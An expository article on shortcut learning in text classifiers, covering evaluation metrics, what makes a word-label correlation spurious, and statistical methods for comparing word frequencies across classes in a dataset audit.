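# Shortcut Learning in Text Classifiers: What Word Frequencies, Document Length and Topic Reveal About a Dataset and a Model

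## Text classifiers, shortcuts and what a dataset audit compares

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail filters separate spam from ordinary messages, and moderation systems sort comments into toxic and acceptable. Developers train such a model on labeled documents, and it learns to use whatever features help separate the classes. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a coincidental difference between the classes in that collection instead of what its developers wanted it to learn. For example, one class may use a certain word more often, contain longer documents or mostly concern one subject. The model then scores well on documents from the same collection but fails on documents where the coincidence no longer holds. Researchers look for such coincidences by comparing the classes of a dataset with one another, which is called a dataset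 audit.

### Training and scoring a classifier

Most classifiers in this literature start from an existing language model. BERT, a model from Google, set the pattern. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a network on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hid most of these, and had the network predict them from the context on both sides. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labels. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the network further on labelled examples of one task. The developer adds a single output layer, which turns the network's internal summary of a document into one score per class, and then adjusts all the weights, old and new, so that the right class tends to score highest. Devlin and colleagues made only three passes over the labelled data when fine-tuning on a standard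 set of language tasks.

Fine-tuning BERT-family models is an old method by the standards of the field, but people still use it. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared such models with two prompted chat models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks. The best fine-tuned model won at sorting news by topic (94.6 points against 91.4), drew level on one sentiment benchmark and lost by less than two points on film reviews, at a small fraction of the cost per document. Newer models have since replaced both chat models, so the margins may well have changed. A cheap specialised classifier makes the most sense when the classes are fixed and there are millions of documents.

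To measure how well a model works, developers hold back some labelled documents from training. They shuffle the collection and split it into a training set, a small validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that they don't use until the end. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a fake-news corpus, Verma (2026) split the documents into sets of 70, 10 and 20 per cent.

To illustrate the measures, suppose a parcel company has 1,000 complaints, 500 from real customers and 500 invented by paid writers, and wants a classifier that spots the fabricated ones. The test set holds 200 complaints, 100 of each kind. The classifier flags 90 of the 200 as fabricated and is right about 80 of those 90.

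- **Accuracy** is the share of correct decisions. The classifier caught 80 fabricated complaints and let 90 genuine ones through, so it was right 170 times out of 200, or 0.85.
- **F1** combines precision (how many of the flagged complaints really are fabricated, here 80 of 90) with recall (how many of the fabricated complaints the classifier flagged, here 80 of 100). It is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.84.
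- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated complaint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. When Verma shuffled the labels at random and trained again, the AUC came out at 0.497, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

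F1 matters most when one class is rare. If only 10 of the 200 complaints were fabricated, a classifier that labeled them all genuine would have an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of zero. AUC is useful because it does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold for flagging.

### Why a random test set cannot expose a shortcut

Suppose the complaint classifier's only rule is to label a text fabricated if it contains the word "refund". The word appears in 80 per cent of the fabricated complaints and 10 per cent of the genuine ones. Shuffling keeps these proportions roughly the same in the training and test sets, so the rule is about 85 per cent accurate on both, and its AUC is also 0.85. The test figures above are consistent with this one-word rule, and equally consistent with a model that had learned to judge whether a customer's story is coherent. If the paid writers later use the word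 less, so that it appears in 10 per cent of both classes, the rule's accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

The general account of shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which draws mostly on image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. The paper sorts decision rules by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on an out-of-distribution test, whose examples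 differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule passes that test too. A random split provides only an in-distribution test, so it can catch overfitting but not shortcuts. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on. Recolouring the stars, for example, would not have revealed that the network relied on location.

Collecting more documents in the same way does not fix the problem, because the new documents will contain the same coincidence. Ordinary training does not favour the intended rule either, since two rules that fit the labels equally well score the same on the training objective. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks tend to settle on whichever rule is easier to learn.

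Experiments with planted features show that a classifier can score well on a random split while relying almost entirely on a meaningless word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took short texts labelled with four emotions and added the word "honestly" to a third of the amused texts, two thirds of the joyful ones, all of the excited ones and none of the neutral ones. BERT, fine-tuned on these texts, reached an accuracy of 0.914 on a test set with the same pattern and 0.203 on one with the pattern reversed. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) put a marker at the start of every negative film review and no positive one. A small language model fine-tuned on these reviews scored about 0.51 on a balanced set, where the marker no longer went with the label. It had scored about 0.87 before fine-tuning, so it had lost an ability it already had. Both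 experiments used much stronger and cleaner features than most real collections contain, so they don't show how often this happens with natural data.

### Cue, confound and shortcut

A cue is any feature of a text that is associated with a class in a given dataset, whether or not a model uses it. "Refund" is a cue for fabricated complaints if it is more frequent in them than in real ones. A confound is a property that differs between the classes and could also explain a classifier's success. If the company asked its paid writers for complaints about billing, while most real customers wrote about lost parcels, then topic is a confound, and a classifier that separates the two groups may only be detecting the topic. A shortcut is a spurious cue that a trained model relies on. "Spurious" means that the association is not part of the intended task, though researchers disagree about which associations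 that covers.

Overfitting is a different fault from shortcut learning, and the random test would reveal it. A classifier that had memorised the order numbers of fabricated complaints would do well in training but badly on the held-out documents.

Leakage is harder to tell apart from a shortcut because both inflate the test score. Leakage occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that would not be available in real use, commonly because a test document has a copy in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, identified eight types and counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields. Inexact copies can also cause leakage. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) examines a dataset in which rewritten versions of existing posts had enlarged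 some classes. After a random split, 50.2 per cent of the 26,228 test records shared an origin with a training record, including every test record in the schizophrenia class. After near-verbatim copies were removed, 30 per cent of the remaining test records still shared an origin with a training record, mostly as paraphrases.

Splitting the data so that all related documents stay on the same side fixes this kind of leakage, but it does not remove a shortcut. In the fake-news corpus that Verma audited, where the genuine articles came from a single news agency, 19.4 per cent of the test documents also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9865, so most of the score had some other source. The use of the terms "leakage" and "shortcut" varies in borderline cases. Verma lists the agency's name in the text as a leakage channel, though it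 fits the definition of a cue just as well.

Social bias and shortcut learning partly overlap. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's gender from the name of a women's college, but they add that only some unfairness problems are shortcuts. CivilComments, a dataset of comments that Sun and Troitskii used, can lead to both faults at once. Mentions of identity groups correlate with the label "toxic" in this dataset, so a model can learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of abuse. Each fault can also occur alone. Reliance on the word "honestly" harms no particular group, while a model that accurately learned the judgements of prejudiced labellers could be unfair without using a shortcut.

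### What an audit lays side by side

For the parcel company, the simplest audit is a table with one column per class.

| Compared | 500 genuine complaints | 500 fabricated complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints containing "refund" | 50 | 400 |
| A word found in one class only | "Sandra", in 30 | "appalled", in 45 |
| Mean length | 140 words | 85 words |
| Main topic | lost or late parcels, 70% | billing, 70% |

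Each row is a possible cue, but the rows are not independent. The difference in how often "refund" appears may be due entirely to the difference in topic. Sandra works on the company's help desk, and the paid writers had never heard of her, so her name is a very reliable sign of a genuine complaint. However, only a few genuine complaints mention her, and the cue will stop working for new complaints once she changes jobs.

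The rows in a real audit depend on how the dataset was made. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated posts about disasters, includes counts of em dashes, hashtags, leftover retweet markers and placeholders for user names and links, along with length in words and characters. Its makers worried that their own processing might have left traces in one class of posts, and they also trained a classifier on such traces alone to see how well it would do.

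That last step answers a question the table cannot, namely how well the cues work in combination. The usual tool is a simple model on simple features. A bag-of-words representation records which words a document contains and how often, and throws away their order, so that "rude but not late" and "late but not rude" come out identical. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) refines the counts by giving more weight to words that occur in few documents. In the version Verma used, a word that appears *tf* times in a document, and in *df* of the *N* training documents, gets the weight

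(1 + ln *tf*) × (ln[(1 + *N*)/(1 + *df*)] + 1).

With 700 training complaints, the second factor is 1 for a word that occurs in all of them, 1.80 for "refund", which occurs in 315, and 4.46 for "Sandra", which occurs in 21. Using "refund" three times multiplies its weight by 2.1 instead of 3. A final step scales every document's list of weights to the same overall size, so that long documents do not count for more.

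Logistic regression turns such features into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and converts z to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). If the only feature is whether "refund" occurs, the best fit to the complaints has a constant of −1.50 and a weight of 3.58. A complaint without the word then has an 18 per cent probability of being fabricated, and a complaint with it 89 per cent. Auditors like this model because they can read every weight, and because nobody would mistake the success of such a simple model for comprehension. Logistic regression or a similar model can also produce a single figure for how well surface features separate the classes in a whole dataset. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports such figures for 15 datasets. In a dataset of medical answers, six surface features separated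 correct answers from hallucinated ones with an AUC of 0.821, while word count alone reached 0.710.

### Two questions

A dataset can contain a cue to the correct label that a model trained on it does not use. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this with MNLI, a large dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86 (the odds of that label when the word is present, divided by the odds when it is absent). This figure describes the dataset and does not depend on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava then took ten cues from the dataset and rewrote examples to remove them while keeping the correct label. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, relied on six.

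Sometimes a model cannot use a cue in the dataset. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes benchmarks of scientific documents in which a logistic regression on content-free surface features matched or beat the competition winners. In some of these benchmarks, the strongest cue was whitespace left over from how the human documents were collected. A fine-tuned model scored well below the winners on those benchmarks, probably because its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could not represent the whitespace. A larger or better-tuned model might have done better.

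A model may also not use an available cue, but this is harder to establish. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied multiple-choice questions in which people had written the correct answers and a language model the wrong ones. Five surface statistics distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.562, a little better than guessing. A model trained on these questions showed no more sign of using the difference than a model trained on paraphrased versions that lacked it. However, Xin trained each model only once and briefly, and their accuracy on the test sets ranged from 19 to 30 per cent, where guessing would give 25. A modest reliance on the cue would have been hard to detect in models that had learned so little of the task.

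## When a link between a word and a label counts as spurious

In any large collection of labelled texts, many words are more common in one class than in another, and some of these differences are legitimate. "Dreadful", for example, appears mostly in negative film reviews, and a good classifier should use it. An auditor therefore has to judge which associations are spurious, because word counts alone can't determine that.

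In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, for example because it arose by chance or because a third factor produced both. Machine learning papers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), because it was irrelevant to the task (104), because using it could do harm (80) or because a person would not use it (53). Some gave more than one reason. These reasons can conflict, since a correlation may hold on new data and still do harm.

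### The claim that every single-word correlation is spurious

The most sweeping answer comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in tasks that require understanding language, all correlations between a single word and a label are spurious. With film reviews as the example, the argument runs like this:

1. The meaning of a text comes from the way its words combine, and a single word carries little information about the meaning of the whole.
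2. Any word can occur in a context that cancels or reverses its usual effect. "Amazing" is normally praise, but a reviewer can write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically.
3. A competent reader knows this and would not judge a review by the presence of "amazing" alone.
4. A model that does judge by it has learned how often reviewers use the word, which is a different thing from learning how language works.
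5. Data meant to test language understanding should therefore offer no reward for single words. Whatever word a text contains, every class should be equally likely.

Each class should be equally likely among texts that contain a given word. This means p(y | x) = 1/|Y|, where x is the presence of the word, y is a class and |Y| is the number of classes. If reviews are either positive or negative and 1,000 of them contain "amazing", 500 of those should be negative. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and they developed a statistical test that flags words whose class shares differ too much from 1/|Y|.

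Gardner and colleagues also limit the claim. They write that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately, and is misleading only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses opinion. They admit that treating words as the "simple features" is somewhat arbitrary. They also accept an exception to the rule in a grammar task, where a model must decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it ("ate spaghetti with forks" against "ate spaghetti with meatballs"). After "have", a phrase that begins with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, and they do not count this link as an artifact.

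The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 5, because a reader who would not rely on "amazing" alone may still treat it as good evidence. Three groups of critics have challenged this move in different ways.

### Informative words and words that change the answer

Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise in restaurant reviews, because the reviewers happen to like pizza. The two correlations have the same status under the competency standard, but Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that they are very different. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easy to imagine, but reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism are not. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" also leaves the opinion the same, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it.

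Eisenstein distinguishes two properties that the competency standard treats as one. A word is informative if its presence shifts the probability of a label, which anyone can check by counting. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word would not change the correct label. Counting cannot establish invariance, because invariance depends on what produces the label. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews to show that either property can occur without the other.

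In this grammar, half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and half of all reviews are favourable. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the correlation between dish and opinion. A pizza review is favourable with probability (1 + α)/2 and a sushi review with probability (1 − α)/2, so if α is 0.6, 80 per cent of pizza reviews are favourable and only 20 per cent of sushi reviews. "Pizza" is then highly informative about the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in a review would not change the writer's opinion, which makes this a classic spurious correlation. The correlation can also reverse. In a town with better sushi, α would be negative, and a classifier that had learned to associate "pizza" with favourable reviews would do worse than guessing.

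Suppose that reviewers use negation half the time, so that "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. "Delicious" then occurs as often in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones, and so does "wasn't". Neither word alone is informative, although changing either would reverse the opinion. The sentiment words in these reviews would pass the competency standard, but people don't write this way. If reviewers instead negate one statement in ten, whatever their opinion, nine out of ten reviews containing "delicious" are favourable. The word then fails the standard even though nothing about the collection is biased. Each further grammatical construction adds another balance that has to hold exactly, so Eisenstein concludes that uninformative words would be extremely rare in real language.

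This is a strong objection to treating the competency standard as a description of unbiased data, but a weaker one to the idea of a deliberately hard test, which need not resemble ordinary writing. Eisenstein proposes treating informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation, and targeting words that are informative even though changing them would not change the label. This requires someone who knows the task well enough to say what the label depends on. It also gives no reason to treat "wasn't" differently from "delicious", since changing either word changes the label, so an auditor who finds negation suspicious but adjectives acceptable needs a further argument.

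### What balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against adding or deleting examples until no single word correlates with a label, which would be the obvious remedy if all such correlations were illegitimate. They say this would remove both too little and too much. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once in each class, so the set is balanced. A model can still get every answer right by memorising the two-word phrases, but it will misread "not very good" if it has learned that "very good" means praise.

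Anyone who objects to single words because context can reverse their meaning should object to pairs of words for the same reason. But balancing the pairs would require as many negative reviews containing "very good" as positive ones, and a model could then learn nothing about the labels from a collection of two-word reviews. More generally, once every combination of words up to the length of the longest document is balanced, the texts contain no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would remove the spurious links and keep the useful ones.

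They also doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable. Writers leave out most of the context, and readers fill it in with default assumptions. A reader asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was would have answered Joe Biden, but the right answer was Donald Trump for a text set in 2019 and Josiah Bartlet for one about the first season of *The West Wing*. The assumption that people are happy when they receive a gift is also usually true but sometimes false. Full balancing would remove these defaults along with real artifacts, such as the link between "cat" and contradiction in one well-known dataset of sentence pairs.

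Schwartz and Stanovsky admit that defaults can mislead. They gave a sentiment classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised by a film but didn't say whether the surprise was pleasant. The model classified it as positive with 99.99 per cent confidence. They would rather have a model abstain in such cases than remove what it has learned about the word "great". They also grant that balancing removes some spurious links and can improve performance on new data. Their argument is therefore mainly against treating balancing as a complete solution for training data. Gardner and colleagues wanted balanced data mainly for evaluation, and only "presumably" for training.

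### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) draw a more useful distinction for an auditor, between words that do not affect the label and words needed to determine it. Researchers have called both directors' names in film reviews and negation in MNLI's sentence-pair inference task "spurious". Replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not change whether a review is favourable. But if one sentence states that a shop opens on Sundays and the other that it does not, removing "not" turns a contradiction into agreement, so nobody could do the task without attending to that word.

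Two probabilities make the distinction precise.

- The **probability of necessity** applies to examples that contain the feature and have the label. It is the probability that the correct label would change if something else took the feature's place.
- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to examples that lack the feature and have some other label. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

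"Spielberg" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity for contradiction but low on sufficiency, because many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, and they concede that by this definition almost every feature of language is spurious to some degree. Necessity therefore determines how a model should treat a feature. A model should ignore a feature with low necessity, but it should use one with high necessity together with its context, and the fault to look for is using that feature alone.

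The two kinds of feature need different tests. To check whether a model relies on a director's name, a tester can swap the name and see whether the prediction changes. Swapping "not" wouldn't reveal a shortcut, because the prediction should change. For features like "not", the tester needs examples that share the feature but have different labels, and writing them introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues showed this with word overlap, a shortcut in which a model predicts that one sentence follows from another because it reuses the same words. On high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, RoBERTa was right 93.6 per cent of the time on MNLI, its training dataset, but 56.2 per cent of the time on HANS, a set of pairs built to expose this shortcut. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so the gap reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliarity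 with those constructions.

Irrelevant and necessary features also call for different remedies. Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks planted in some MNLI examples, with a necessary one, word overlap. For each feature, they split the examples into those with it and those without it, balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in their training data. Erasing the exclamation marks from a model's internal representation of the text reduced accuracy only slightly, while erasing overlap reduced it a great deal. Removing every flagged word from a dataset, without checking which ones the task needs, is likely to do the same kind of damage.

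Both probabilities are laborious to estimate because they concern the labels a text would have had if it had been different, and no dataset contains those labels. Domain knowledge is enough for clear cases such as "Spielberg", but for the rest, somebody has to edit examples and judge the results. Whether a word's link to a label is spurious can also vary from text to text. "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to a reviewer's opinion, but not in a review that says a film is as good as *Titanic*.

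### Three ways a non-causal link arises

Knowing where a link came from helps an auditor predict when it will fail. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways such a link can arise in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, and they built artificial versions of each to test a training method meant to suppress unstable cues. They took their causal terms from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which gives more natural examples.

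In a **label-generated feature**, the label comes first and leads to the word. Many inference datasets pay people to write a sentence that contradicts a given one, and the quickest way is to insert "not". According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with contradiction in these datasets but not in text written under more natural conditions. The link would break if people wrote the sentences without a label in mind and others labelled them afterwards. Grunenwald and colleagues created this kind of feature artificially by inserting "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews, depending on whether the label was "helpful" or "unhelpful".

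**Confounding**, in the strict causal sense, means that a common cause produces both the feature and the label. Veitch and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothing, and people who buy books may be more likely to click "helpful". Cheerful words then predict helpfulness, even though cheerfulness doesn't make a review more useful. Comparing book reviews only with other book reviews would remove the link. The link would also weaken if the classifier were used on a site that sells mostly clothing.

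**Selection** ties a feature to a label through the choice of examples. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films rarely get that many unless they are excellent. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 horror films and half of 1,000 romantic comedies are well rated. If 100 good and 10 bad horror films have enough reviews, along with 400 good and 400 bad comedies, then 91 per cent of the horror films in the dataset are well rated, against 50 per cent of the comedies. Words such as "haunted" now predict a high score. Without the rule, the link would disappear. Grunenwald and colleagues linked length to genre in the same way, without altering any text, by keeping mostly long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers.

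All three mechanisms can produce identical word counts, so an auditor has to find out how the dataset was made to tell them apart. More than one can affect the same word, and that word may also have a causal link to the label. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the words they inserted are much simpler than natural cues, whose causes are far harder to separate.

### Hard cases

In the fake-news corpus that Verma audited, the name "Reuters" appears in 99.21 per cent of the genuine articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. If the task is to judge truth, the name is irrelevant in the sense of Joshi and colleagues, because adding "(Reuters)" to an invented story does not make it true. The link exists because the corpus takes its genuine articles from one agency, and including genuine articles from other sources would break it. The problem extends to the agency's whole style. *SoK* (2023),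 a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, tests a neural classifier with a reported accuracy of 0.995 on the same corpus. The test used 100 true articles from Reuters, 100 from *The New York Times*, and modified versions of both sets. The classifier could not effectively separate true from untrue articles in either modified set, and its accuracy on the modified Reuters set was 0.507.

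If the task is to identify an article's source, the same word is excellent evidence. Even then, whether it helps depends on which articles the classifier will be applied to. The name would be missing from copied articles whose credits have been cut, and it would be misleading in forgeries.

In natural language inference, the word "not" has both a legitimate and a spurious link to the label "contradiction". It often decides whether two sentences contradict each other, but writers hired to produce the sentences also overuse it when they need a contradiction. A model is doing the task if it interprets "not" together with the rest of both sentences, but it is relying on the writers' habit if it answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears in the second sentence, whatever the first sentence states. The audit can measure the total association between "not" and the label but cannot separate the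 two sources. Sentence pairs written without a target label would give some idea of how much each source contributes.

In toxicity detection, adding an insult to a civil comment usually makes it toxic. An insult is therefore nearly sufficient for the toxic label, and a moderation model has to use it. The exceptions are comments that quote an insult to report it or use one among friends. The competency standard would still count the correlation between insults and toxicity as spurious, so it is poorly suited to a practical filter.

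Names of identity groups are a harder case. Bell and Wang treat the large amount of online abuse aimed at many minority groups as a stable fact, so the link between group names and toxicity in CivilComments is probably not peculiar to that dataset. But a model that uses the link rates innocent mentions as more toxic, and these often come from members of the group. Bell and Wang cite research in which toxicity detectors often rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. Because the link probably holds on new data but does harm, an auditor has to decide whether to call a link spurious when it fails on new data or when it does harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky have doubts about balancing, but they make an exception for social biases, which they would rather models did not learn.

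Veitch and colleagues note that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. The detail is what makes it helpful, so padding a review with empty sentences would make it longer but no more useful. A shop can still reasonably use length to predict which existing reviews readers will like. But if it starts paying reviewers according to the classifier's score, they will learn to pad their reviews, and the link between length and helpfulness will weaken.

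### Stating the task and the population first

Whether a link counts as spurious depends on what the model is for and which texts it will be used on. Veitch and colleagues therefore leave the decision to the analyst, since using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable in one application and not in another. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify the new data on which a correlation is supposed to hold. Unless they do, requiring it to hold on new data can't separate spurious correlations from the rest, because any correlation fails in some possible population.

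Before looking at any counts, an auditor should therefore write down what makes a label correct for the intended task and which population of texts the model will be used on. An auditor who waits until afterwards can too easily call a cue spurious because the model failed, or legitimate because the score was good.

For the parcel company, the task might be to decide whether the events in a complaint really happened. The help-desk worker's name, "Sandra", is evidence that the writer has dealt with the company, though it does not make the complaint true. The classifier may reasonably use the name to sort last year's backlog. But if it will screen new complaints for the next five years, the auditor should count the name as spurious, because people who invent complaints may learn to mention Sandra even if she still works there.

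## Comparing word frequencies across classes

The simplest audit is to count how often each word occurs in each class. The auditor then has to rank thousands of words, and the common measures rank them very differently. Suppose the parcel company now has 100,000 complaints, half genuine and half fabricated, and wants to check 10,000 words for a link with the fabricated class. Three of those words show how the measures differ.

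| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints containing it | 400 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Fabricated complaints among these | 260 | 9 | 10,500 |
| Class share | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.525 |
| Document frequency, fabricated class | 0.52% | 0.018% | 21% |
| Document frequency, genuine class | 0.28% | 0.002% | 19% |
| PMI | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| LMI, in millionths | 682 | 53 | 5,123 |
| Odds ratio | 1.86 | 9.0 | 1.13 |
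| z-statistic | 6.0 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

### From counts to a ranking

**Class-conditional document frequency** is the share of a class's documents that contain a given word. It is easy to confuse with the class share, which takes all the documents that contain the word and measures the share that belong to the class. Word B has a class share of 0.90, but only 0.02 per cent of fabricated complaints contain it.

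**Pointwise mutual information** (PMI) compares how often a word *w* and a class *y* occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(*w*, *y*) = ln [p(*w*, *y*) / (p(*w*) p(*y*))] = ln [p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*)].

In a balanced dataset, p(*y*) is the same for every class, so PMI ranks words only by class share, as Gardner and colleagues point out. Word B therefore ranks first, although nine complaints out of ten is weak evidence. A strict PMI ranking of a real dataset would start with words that occur only once.

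Many auditors deal with this by ignoring words below a minimum frequency. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, object that the rarest remaining words then top the list. They cite a popular list of the baby names that best signal educated parents. It included only names used at least ten times, and they suspect that most of the top names were used barely more often than that.

**Local mutual information** (LMI) multiplies PMI by the probability that the word and the class occur together:

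LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) × ln [p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*)].

This moves C far ahead of the other two. LMI also favours common words in real datasets. SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) contains about 550,000 training pairs of sentences, each labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used LMI to rank SNLI's two-word phrases by their link with contradiction. "In the" came first, with 33,127 uses and a class share of only 0.42, where chance would give 0.33. "Nobody is" came sixth, though all 1,784 of its uses were in contradictions. When Román Jaimes replaced the joint probability with the logarithm of the joint count, "nobody is" moved to first place. For the three words in the complaints, this version gives 1.46 for A, 1.29 for B and 0.45 for C. The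 logarithmic version produces a more readable list, but it has no built-in threshold that separates real links from chance.

The **z-statistic** does have one. It measures how many standard errors the observed class share p̂ lies from the share p₀ expected by chance, for a word that occurs in *n* documents:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/*n*).

For A, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. Its share of 0.65 is 0.15 above one half, so z is 6.0. For C, the standard error is only 0.0035, so a much smaller departure from one half gives a z of 7.1.

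The **odds ratio** uses all four cells of a two-by-two table:

| | Fabricated | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| With word A | 260 | 140 |
| Without word A | 49,740 | 49,860 |

For A, the odds ratio is (260 × 49,860)/(140 × 49,740), or 1.86. Unlike the class share, it does not change if the company collects more complaints of one kind, which makes it convenient for unbalanced datasets. But it does not measure certainty, and B again gets the highest value. **Fisher's exact test** does measure certainty. It holds the row and column totals fixed and adds up the probabilities of every table at least as lopsided as the observed one. If ten complaints containing B fell into the classes at random, the probability that nine or more were fabricated would be 0.011. A z of 2.5 would give 0.006, which is too low because the normal curve is a poor approximation for so few documents. Fisher's test is therefore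 safer for rare words.

### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues looked for the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's word proportions from the other's, the top Democratic word was "to" and the top Republican word was "the". The odds ratio had the opposite problem and favored rare words. A Republican's odds of using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for a form of "baby".

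Their solution is to add imaginary prior counts to each word before comparing the classes, and then to divide the difference by its standard error. If a word occurs *a* times among the *N*₁ words of one class and *b* times among the *N*₂ words of the other, the difference in log-odds is

δ = ln [(*a* + α)/(*N*₁ + α₀ − *a* − α)] − ln [(*b* + α)/(*N*₂ + α₀ − *b* − α)],

where α is the prior count for this word and α₀ is the total of the prior counts for all words. The variance of δ is roughly 1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α), and the final score is δ divided by the square root of that.

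The prior counts come from a larger body of text, so words that are common everywhere get large prior counts. Suppose each class of complaints has 5 million words, no complaint repeats a word, and the auditor adds 10 million imaginary words of general English to each class. C is as common in general English as in the complaints, so its prior count is 20,000. A and B are ten times rarer in general English than in the complaints, so their prior counts are 40 and 1. Without the prior, A scores 5.9, B 2.1 and C 7.1. With it, A scores 5.4, B still 2.1 and C 4.1. A now ranks first because it is moderately frequent and differs clearly between the classes, which is what most auditors want, but a smaller prior would have left C on top. An audit that uses this method should report the size and source of the prior.

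In the Senate speeches, dividing by the standard error ranked plausible words highly, but "the", "of" and "be" also stayed high on the Republican list. With a prior based on Senate speeches across many topics, words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

### Testing thousands of words at once

If none of the 10,000 words had a real link with the fabricated class, testing each at the 0.01 level would still flag about 100. The **Bonferroni correction** divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives one in a million, or a one-sided threshold of about z = 4.75. A and C pass this threshold, but B does not. Also testing for words linked to genuine complaints doubles the number of tests to 20,000 and raises the threshold to 4.89.

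The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 1 per cent, but it misses many real links between words and classes. At a threshold of 4.75, a word that appears in 400 complaints passes only if at least 62 per cent of them belong to one class. A word that appears in fewer than 23 complaints cannot pass even if all of them are fabricated.

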